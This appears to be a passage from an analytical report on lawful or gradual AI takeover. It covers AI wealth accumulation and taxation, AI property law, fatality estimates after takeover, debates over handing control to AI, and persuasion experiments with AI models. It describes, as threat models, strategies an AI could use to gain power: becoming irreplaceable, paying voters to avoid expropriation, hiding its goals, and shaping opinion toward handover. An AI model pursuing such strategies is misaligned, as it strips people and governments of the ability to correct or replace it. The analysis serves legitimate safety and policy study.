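Restrepo argues that total wages wouldn't fall because people could always set up a zone without AGI and work as before, so their work can't be worth less in the new economy than in the old one. But his old economy has no computing capital. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model already use machines, and would have to keep paying for them. At the start, a unit of labour with 4.6 units of capital produces about 2.1 units of output. After full automation, the same capital could earn 2.3 without any workers, so a zone that had to rent it would have nothing left for wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails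 if work needs other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to make many of these more plentiful.

The two models therefore differ on how well workers would live, but in both, workers' share of income shrinks. Neither shows who would own the machines. Korinek and Suh assume a single typical household that owns all the capital, so its gains as an investor can make up for the wages it loses.

### Who would own the capital

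Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of full automation, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily. In the past, capital accumulation limited its own effect on inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more hammers, each one earned less and workers earned more. Robots that don't need workers would stay useful however many there were.

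Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer people who have wealth often hold much of it in a house, which doesn't help build robots, and few of them can invest in private AI companies.

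After full automation, inequality would settle at a high level if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same returns, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. It would keep growing if some owners saved more or invested better. Trammell and Patel expect the owners who gain the most to be patient, take the right amount of risk and stop their heirs from spending the money. They have families and foundations in mind, but an AI with property might fit this description even better. It wouldn't need to pay for food or retirement, and it wouldn't die and leave its fortune to heirs who might spend it, though it would start with almost nothing.

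Evidence that any of this has begun is limited. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models how automation could concentrate wealth, notes that studies disagree on whether AI is displacing workers in the economy as a whole.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an economy in which an AI entity already owns all the capital. They suggest the model could also describe a world where a few people own the AI industry, have all the goods they want, and leave nearly all the profits to be reinvested. AI systems might then make most of the investment decisions.

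Legally, those few people would own everything. Whether AI had taken over would depend on whether they could still change how things were run. An owner who can replace the AI or sell the company has control, even if he never uses it. If nothing can replace the AI and nobody can understand what it does, ownership may give him only an income. Davidson's objection to gradual disempowerment is that human owners would collect all the profits of an automated economy. That could be true even if people were not in charge.

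### How fast a small share could grow

Suppose that AI systems hold 1% of the world's wealth, either in their own right or through companies that people no longer control. Their wealth grows by 30% a year and everyone else's by 5%. After $t$ years, the ratio of AI-held wealth to the rest is

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.30}{1.05}\right)^t.$$

AI systems hold half of all wealth after about 21.5 years and 95% after about 35. If governments take 10% of AI-held capital each year and spend it, that capital grows by 17% a year instead of 30%, and AI systems take about 42 years to reach half of all wealth. The levy would have to be $1 - 1.05/1.30$, or about 19%, to stop AI's share from rising.

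The outcome also depends on what governments do with the money. If they invest it on people's behalf and it grows by 5% a year, like the rest of people's wealth, a 10% levy is enough to keep AI's share of wealth below half forever.

| Years | AI's share with no levy | With a 10% levy that governments spend | With a 10% levy that they invest for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 42% | 8% | 8% |
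| 30 | 86% | 21% | 17% |
| 40 | 98% | 43% | 30% |
| Long run | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 48% |

In this example, people become about five and a half times as rich over 35 years without a levy, but total wealth grows about a hundredfold.

The difference in growth rates matters much more than the starting point. If AI systems began with 0.01% of wealth instead of 1%, they would reach half in about 43 years. If they began with 1% but their wealth grew by 10% a year instead of 30%, they would take about 99 years.

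A gap of 25 percentage points would be hard to sustain for decades. If the AI's wealth grew faster because it invested better, people could buy shares in the same companies or hire a similar AI to manage their savings. A difference in saving could more easily explain the gap. If everyone earned a 30% annual return and people spent five-sixths of theirs, their wealth would grow by 5% a year, while the wealth of an AI that spent nothing would grow by 30%. But by year 35 the world's total wealth would be growing by almost 29% a year, well above the 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

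### Taxing AI-held capital

Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI entity's capital to a growing tree, because a government that harvests too much now leaves less to harvest later. Their tax applies to the capital itself as well as its returns, like the levy in the example. In their simplest case, the best tax rate is $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is how much people value consumption next year relative to consumption now. If $\beta$ is 0.96, the rate is 4%. It rises to about 11% if people are less willing to accept big differences in consumption between years and the capital would grow by 20% a year before tax.

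Using 30% growth in the same formula gives a tax of about 14%, still below the 19% needed to stop AI's share from rising in the example. A government that wanted only to give people the best consumption over time might therefore choose a tax that let AI's share keep rising. To prevent this, it would have to care about who owns the capital, apart from its effect on consumption, and accept slower growth.

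The usual economic reasons for taxing AI may also have little to do with ownership. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that the best time to start taxing AI is when people who do mental work begin to consider manual jobs. That could happen long before AI systems hold much wealth, or while they hold none.

The tax would also be hard to collect because capital can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year, and at the 30% in the example it would take about a year and a half. Robot factories that don't need local workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international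 waters or space. Countries could agree on a common tax, but one that stayed out might attract so much capital that the others could no longer afford to punish it.

### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

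Once machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more machines, which then produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would keep speeding up, although he notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. In his simplified model, a country's output after $t$ years is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is its starting output and $k$ is a constant. Larger economies grow faster under this equation. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only two and a half times, and the first has 86% of the total. When the first has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

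Countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To prevent this, a leading country needs more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since an expansion like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take it to about 70%. Cutting off trade with other countries would be expensive, but if output doubled every year or faster, the leader could soon make up the loss.

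Copying is a more serious obstacle, because everyone else can imitate the technology that the leader has to invent. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. For example, an AI might teach German workers to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

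A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once no human knew them. A rival can't place a human spy in a company whose whole staff is AI. This would help an AI more than a country, because a country's people would still want to know what was going on.

Davidson also considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital. If it acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. He expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow, but later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had improved very quickly beforehand.

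An AI that tried to get rich lawfully would be more like this company than like a country. It could coordinate its work better than either and refuse any sale that helped its rivals. But under Davidson's growth equation, whoever is already largest has the advantage, so an AI-run economy with 1% of world output would fall further behind unless it also had better technology or saved much more than everyone else. The AI would also lack a country's courts and army, and its factories would be subject to some government's rules, at least until it could build them in space.

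### Owning property without being a person

An AI can't currently own property in its own name. The law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services (*Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, 2026). Some American legislators want to make this explicit. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The bill is in committee and has not passed the House (Ohio House, *House Bill 469*). In September, James reported that a Kentucky state representative had proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person (*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

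These bills would deny AI the kind of property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose as a way to keep the peace. They would do less to restrain an AI that managed property for others. The imaginary farmland buyer used companies with human directors, who could still sign whatever the AI recommended. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the line between managing property and owning it "can dissolve quickly in practice".

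Software might also end up with no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a program that writes a newsletter, collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. It would keep running even if the record of its owner disappeared. Some people might lose the record on purpose, because a tax-filing service without a traceable owner, for example, could avoid tax and undercut competitors that pay it.

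Fagan thinks existing property law could deal with such programs. A program on a private server could belong to the server's owner, and one on a large cloud service could belong to the first person who gains access and takes charge of it. Governments could offer a reward when nobody has enough incentive to do so. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests adapting the law that lets courts seize a ship and hear a case against the ship itself. A court could similarly seize the money an AI needs to operate.

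These remedies seem workable for a newsletter program. A superintelligence could make them much harder to use by keeping its passwords secret and storing copies of itself in many countries. Legal personhood would allow people to sue an AI, but courts could still find little to seize. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents Claudio Zucca's argument that owners could divide their activities among many AI entities, each with very little money, because creating one costs almost nothing. Dividing assets this way would also defeat a limit on how much each AI could own. If the limit were $1 billion, an AI could spread $1 trillion across a thousand companies.

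In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose any legal personhood for AI. Their recommendations include keeping humans in control and requiring registration and readable decisions. Registration could help officials notice that one AI was behind many companies, if the people who registered them told the truth.

### Would a government take the property back?

If AI systems held 95% of capital and had no vote, people would have an obvious reason to take that capital from them. Since property depends on the state to enforce it, a parliament could impose a very high tax or cancel the AI systems' legal claims. An AI that expected this might accumulate less. It might also acquire weapons to protect itself, but then the takeover would no longer be peaceful.

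A government could hardly pay fair compensation for the AI's property, because the AI would own 19 times as much as everyone else combined. The government would have to take most of the property without paying.

The reply is that by then the government might depend on the AI. Davidson's imagined company would try to create this dependence while it fought lawsuits over its monopoly. A parliament could nationalize the country's power stations, but if only one AI knew how to run them, the parliament would have to keep that AI in charge. If the AI threatened to cut off the power, its takeover would no longer be peaceful, but it might not need to make a threat if everybody already knew the power would fail without it.

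A lot would therefore depend on whether the government could replace the AI. If several companies offered systems of similar quality, another system might be running the power stations within a few weeks. Replacement would be much harder if one AI, or a group of AIs working together, had a monopoly. Governments could prepare by keeping a rival system in use, even if it cost more.

In the example, governments also have decades to act. After ten years AI holds only 8% of wealth and would be easy to tax, though voters might not yet see a reason to tax it. After twenty years it holds 42%, which would be hard to miss, and people still own more than half. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could be easier in an automated economy while democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to make them work hard. They also point out that people who aren't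 needed for production can still have power if they can destroy things. That might persuade an AI to share its wealth, but only if people threatened violence.

An AI could also make expropriation unpopular by paying people. After 35 years in the example, 1% of its capital would be worth almost as much as all the wealth in the world at the start. Giving people that amount in a single year would add about 18% to their wealth and reduce the AI's growth that year only from 30% to just under 29%. Voters might prefer the payments to seizing the AI's property.

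## What would happen to people afterwards, and whether it would be wrong

An AI that owned nearly everything could pay people generously for centuries, or stop paying them the following year. A peaceful takeover kills nobody, but people could still die once the AI was in control, as almost everyone does in *AI 2027*. A violent takeover could also be followed by a long, comfortable peace for the survivors. Any estimate of how many people would die therefore has to separate deaths during the takeover from deaths after it.

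### How many people might die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then alive will die in expectation, and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction. The 50% is an average over many possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

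Greenblatt counts as takeover only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. His estimate excludes power gained through trade in which the AIs largely keep their deals, so it excludes the honest buyer of farmland. It probably includes Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which follows most of the rules but deceives everyone about its goals. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the definition well, because nobody seizes power.

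He considers three ways people might die. Killing them might help the AI take power or keep it. The AI's factories and power stations might make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Or the AI might actually want to kill people, or to change them so much that they would consider it as bad as death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths | Would it apply after a peaceful takeover? |
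|---|---|---|---|
| Taking and keeping power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average | Only if the AI later kills people to keep power |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction | Yes |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction | Yes |

The figures for taking and keeping power assume that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. Together the three causes give a chance of extinction of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

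$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

If nobody died from the AI taking or keeping power, the other two causes would still leave a little under a 20% chance of extinction and would kill about a third of people on average. Peace would prevent only about a third of the expected deaths, because most come from what the AI builds once it is in charge.

Greenblatt didn't intend his figures for this case, and they could be too high or too low for it. An AI that had kept its bargains for decades might go on keeping them, and people might have asked for protection while they still had something to sell. The farmers in the earlier example could have demanded a permanent right to buy food at a fixed price. But a peaceful takeover by one AI could follow several failed violent attempts by others, and those attempts could kill many people. People might also fight back once they saw what the new factories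 were doing to the climate, and the AI might then kill to keep its power.

### The price of leaving people alive

The figure for industrial expansion would be much higher if Greenblatt didn't think an AI would lose so little by sparing people. Keeping them alive would probably slow its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month is one part in 12 billion of a billion years, and an AI that spread through space might use its resources for longer than that. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually have.

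An AI would therefore need to care about people only very slightly to let them live. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it would care at least that much, either for its own reasons or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, might pay it to. He then allows a 20% chance that slight care wouldn't be enough. That gives

$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68,$$

or roughly a 70% chance that slight care exists and saves most people from industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care a good deal more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

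People already spend money on things they hardly care about. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, Paul Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Humanity would happily spend far more than that on preserving the environment or showing respect to gods that most people are pretty sure don't exist.

People kept alive with so few resources might not have pleasant lives. An AI that cared only slightly about them could destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take a trillionth of its resources. He counts being uploaded this way as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection. Preserving the Earth would use more resources than either option, but probably less than a billionth of the AI's total.

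Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them, however little it gained. It could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the sun. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence, which could rival the first even if people could not. One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human with fewer resources than it takes to keep the human alive. The guards could prevent people from building a rival, but people would have little freedom.

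The dispute is mostly about whether the AI would care about humans at all. Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He gives the example of horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived and which remain because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something *like* humans, but he thinks it might then build its own improved version and have no use for the originals, much as people who set out to preserve nature might first remove the parts they found cruel.

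Christiano thinks this is far too confident about the psychology of minds that don't exist yet. He argues that training produces messy preferences, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it in many ways. A reader who replied to Greenblatt accepted his reasoning but couldn't put the chance of slight care above 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that slight care saves people from about 70% to 12%. So two people can agree on every other step and still disagree about whether most of humanity survives, and neither has any measurements to support their estimate.

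Even an AI that cares about people may not act on it. It could be impatient, so that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it wants by waiting a month, although Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also be readier to accept a deal instead of taking over. It might also never act on something that mattered so little to it, just as companies and governments are bad at handling small, easy priorities unrelated to their main work.

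Competition between AIs is a more serious difficulty, and Christiano considers conflict between them the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two equally large AI companies double their factories every month and will eventually divide space in proportion to their size. If one gives up a month's growth to keep the air breathable, it will be half as large as its rival and get a third of the total instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, although the two together would lose almost nothing if both delayed.

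This could make a lawful takeover by many competing companies more dangerous for the people living afterwards than a takeover by one AI. The two companies could avoid the problem by agreeing to slow down together. Superintelligent companies might be good at making such agreements, but they would still have to want one.

### Barnett's robots

If everyone survives and lives well, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong when AI systems own nearly everything. Matthew Barnett has argued in an online discussion that perhaps nothing has. He imagines robots that look like robots and are made of silicon instead of carbon, but behave exactly as humans do and feel happiness and pain in the same way. Over time, they lawfully come to own the vast majority of the world's wealth.

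Barnett sees no reason to worry about this, because the robots matter morally as much as anyone else. Humans are legally allowed to get rich, so he thinks the robots should be too. He then challenges anyone who worries about a peaceful takeover by real AI systems to name a moral difference between the two cases.

He rejects the answer that humanlike robots would never turn on humans, because humans have committed genocide against other humans and the robots might do the same, although he thinks this is very unlikely. He also rejects the answer that the robots would share human values, because humans don't all share the same values. China and the United States, for example, want different things.

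A participant in the discussion agreed that such robots should have rights, as should some AI systems that are much less like people. His objection was that, whatever rights an AI has once it exists, its makers choose what kind of AI to create, and some choices would lead to a better world than others. He compared AI developers to nursery staff who learn from an oracle that the babies in their care will one day have enormous influence. The staff should take more trouble than usual over how those babies grow up.

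Earlier in the discussion, he had also worried that AI systems in charge of a peaceful, lawful world could later decide that humans use too many resources. They could reduce humans' rights through proper legal procedures, and then reduce their numbers until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve. Barnett basically agreed that people should try to shape the future, but felt he still hadn't got his point across, and then offered the robots as another way to explain it.

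An AI could reduce the human population without killing anyone. If every couple had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become about eight million in ten generations. The AI could bring this about by offering couples enough money to stop at one. Each couple would be free to refuse, and no law would treat anyone badly.

People now rely on elections and courts to stop a government from legislating against them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections depend partly on governments needing the people they govern. Michael Dickens (2026) similarly argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that, once superintelligence exists, people would have civil liberties only if whoever controlled it allowed them. Dickens would prefer to pause AI development, but as a fallback he sketches a gradual process that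 keeps power balanced by giving everyone an AI that protects their interests.

Barnett's example shows that being made of silicon isn't a good reason to deny someone property. It is less successful as a defence of takeover, because owning most of the wealth is different from holding power that nobody can take back. If one human family lawfully bought up the world and put itself beyond the reach of any vote or court, most people would object, and they could object to the robots for the same reason.

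The example also assumes that the robots can feel. If real AI systems feel nothing, a world in which they own everything benefits only the humans they choose to support, and Barnett's argument from the robots' rights doesn't apply. If they do feel, they may soon far outnumber humans, since software is easy to copy. Humans would then be a small minority even in a fair democracy. Barnett would presumably accept that result. Many people would reject it, but they would need a reason that doesn't also justify denying the vote to a fast-growing group of humans.

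### Rule by a benevolent AI

Some people, known as handoverists, think that humanity *should* hand over control once an AI is wise and kind enough. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that a version of this idea, called handover, is common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Supporters compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. Likewise, they argue, if an AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it take charge might be irrational or even unethical.

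The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out a lot. Insurers can count crashes, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better. Nobody can measure how well a civilisation is run in the same way, because people disagree about what it should be trying to do. A passenger in a self-driving car also chooses where to go and can switch back to an ordinary car later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the article's account of his views on the day it appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that legitimacy and self-determination matter too much to give up for efficiency or security. He had earlier said that people will want to hand over safety-critical decisions but keep many others, even if AI would decide better. These views are compatible if people can take the safety-critical decisions back. Connor Williams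 (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at the company have been more explicit.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo argues in *Handing over humanity* (November 2026) that even a successful handover would be a serious loss. People would be well looked after, but they would no longer direct their civilisation. She doubts that democracy would mean much in such a civilisation, or that people would have a satisfying way to be useful to one another. She also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. On her reading, the blogger Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. That condition matters a great deal because a misaligned AI would also try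 to pass any tests they used.

An easy reply to Teslo is that most people don't direct civilisation now. A voter in a country of 200 million has almost no chance of deciding an election, and no say in what other countries do. If an AI provided better hospitals and kept the peace, that voter would give up little influence in return for a much better life.

This reply treats self-government as something each person has a small share of. It can also belong to a group, which can lose it even if no member had much influence alone. Gadomski, in *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, draws on the anti-colonial struggles of the twentieth century to argue that self-determination is fundamentally a claim against hierarchy between groups. Gadomski's subject is migration, but the argument would also apply to an AI that ruled well. On this view, a colonized people had a complaint even if its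 rulers provided excellent railways and honest judges. A defender of handover could answer that colonial rulers mostly governed in their own interests, and that an aligned AI would be more like a very good civil service, although people can dismiss a civil service.

How bad handover looks also depends on the alternative. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who doesn't want handover, but thinks that nobody can stop superintelligence now and that human extinction would be much worse. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's similar view that many people in the industry accept AI rule because they consider it inevitable rather than good.

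Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls handover deeply unwanted, but thinks every other proposal except not building superintelligence at all is either worse or too unstable to last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposes something in between, which is to build smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would have to hold for every company and country that could break it, which is the kind of instability that worries Mowshowitz. If it could hold, people would have an option besides the employee's two, handover and extinction.

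### Could people consent to it?

A handover might seem acceptable if people agreed to it, but so far they haven't. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace people with machines, and that people wouldn't if asked. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

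An AI that wanted control would have good reason to change people's opinions. At one extreme, it could alter their brains so that they approved of it. Greenblatt counts this as a form of death, and hardly anyone would call it consent. At the other extreme, it could govern a city well for ten years and let people see the results. Most real cases would fall in between, where it is hard to say at what point persuasion stops being legitimate.

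Even if AI systems are honest, a vote to hand over control might not show real consent. Suppose that 30% of voters favour a handover, and that 55% do after discussing it with their AI assistants for a year. The assistants say nothing false, but each picks facts that its user finds moving, mentioning hospital waiting lists to one voter and a corrupt mayor to another. The voters might have changed their minds for good reasons, or they might have moved just as far the other way if the assistants had picked different facts. One test would be to give some voters assistants that argue against the handover. If support still rose, the result would be stronger evidence of consent. This test works only while people have access to AI systems with different aims, so a vote held before one system dominates is better evidence than a vote held afterwards.

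Dependence causes a separate problem. People who rely on an AI for food and electricity may vote to keep it in charge because they can't imagine managing without it. They aren't mistaken, and the AI hasn't threatened them. But if voting it out would mean going hungry, their vote is weak evidence of what they would have chosen before they depended on it.

The hardest problem is that people couldn't withdraw their consent. John Stuart Mill argued that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Some philosophers think that a people also can't permanently give up its right to govern itself. A handover would also bind those who voted against it and everyone born later. Constitutions bind later generations too, but most can be amended.

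An agreement could include a way out, such as a promise by the AI to return control if a majority asked for it in a vote held every ten years. If the AI kept that promise, and people could still run things themselves, they would never have lost control, so there would have been no takeover. Otherwise, they would have been wrong about what they were agreeing to. People could therefore knowingly agree to a takeover only if they understood that the handover was permanent and chose it anyway, and their vote for it would also have to satisfy the grandchildren who would live under it.

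## Experiments on persuasion and on whether AI models choose force

An AI that wanted people to hand over control willingly would have to be good at changing their minds and prefer persuasion to force. Researchers have tested current AI models on both. In nearly all of these experiments, people told the model what to argue for or which side to play, so the results show what models can do and how they behave in a role, but are much weaker evidence about what an AI would choose for its own ends.

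### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

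One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points toward its side in conversation, compared with a control group. A 200-word message written by the same kind of model had much less effect. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could change people's opinions of candidates in real elections. The models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that talking with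 a pro-Harris model for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris.

That is a shift in attitude rather than votes, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump. But the effects were larger than those of typical political adverts, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the change remained more than a month later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

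Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. Knowing about the attempt may have made people more resistant. But they had also agreed to sit through the whole argument, which few voters would do at home.

### What made the models persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently after their main training. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

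An inexpensive technique worked better. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The first model then wrote at least a dozen possible replies each time, and the researchers sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. Someone could therefore have a persuasive AI without owning the best model.

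The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values was less effective than that simple instruction.

Accuracy often fell. Of the 466,769 factual claims that the researchers checked, 81% were more accurate than not. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues' models also made mistakes, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that these were more common when a model supported right-wing positions.

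The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. An AI with enough true facts to support its case might therefore lose little by being honest, but one with a weak case would have a reason to invent facts. People can end up believing something false whether or not the AI invents facts. In other experiments, conversations with AI have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that such conversations can also talk people into them.

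### AI against expert persuaders

A superintelligence would supposedly persuade better than any human, and current models already out-persuade some highly skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, some of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. The groups included tournament winners, who were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

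| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

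The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it wait as long as a debater and write about as little. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 with these limits. People were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

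This result counts against a simple extrapolation to superintelligence. A model that wins by supplying more facts is limited by how much people can read. A superintelligence might understand its listeners well enough to persuade them in a few words, but current models show little sign of that ability, since the slowed AI was no better than a very good human debater.

People also acted on what the AI told them. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to the fundraiser about 7 pence more. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found sizable effects on charitable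 donations and on signing real petitions, in experiments with 14,779 people. However, signing a petition is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up political power.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, researchers again contacted participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Researchers also detected no effect on a new donation four and a half months after the fundraising experiment. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

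### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people can talk about whatever they like. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

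Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average.) One open argument with a chatbot, which another group had at the end of the study, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21.

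The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade, and 40% of those people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less convincing than a long discussion.

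People in the secret persuasion group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would have more effect but would be easier to catch.

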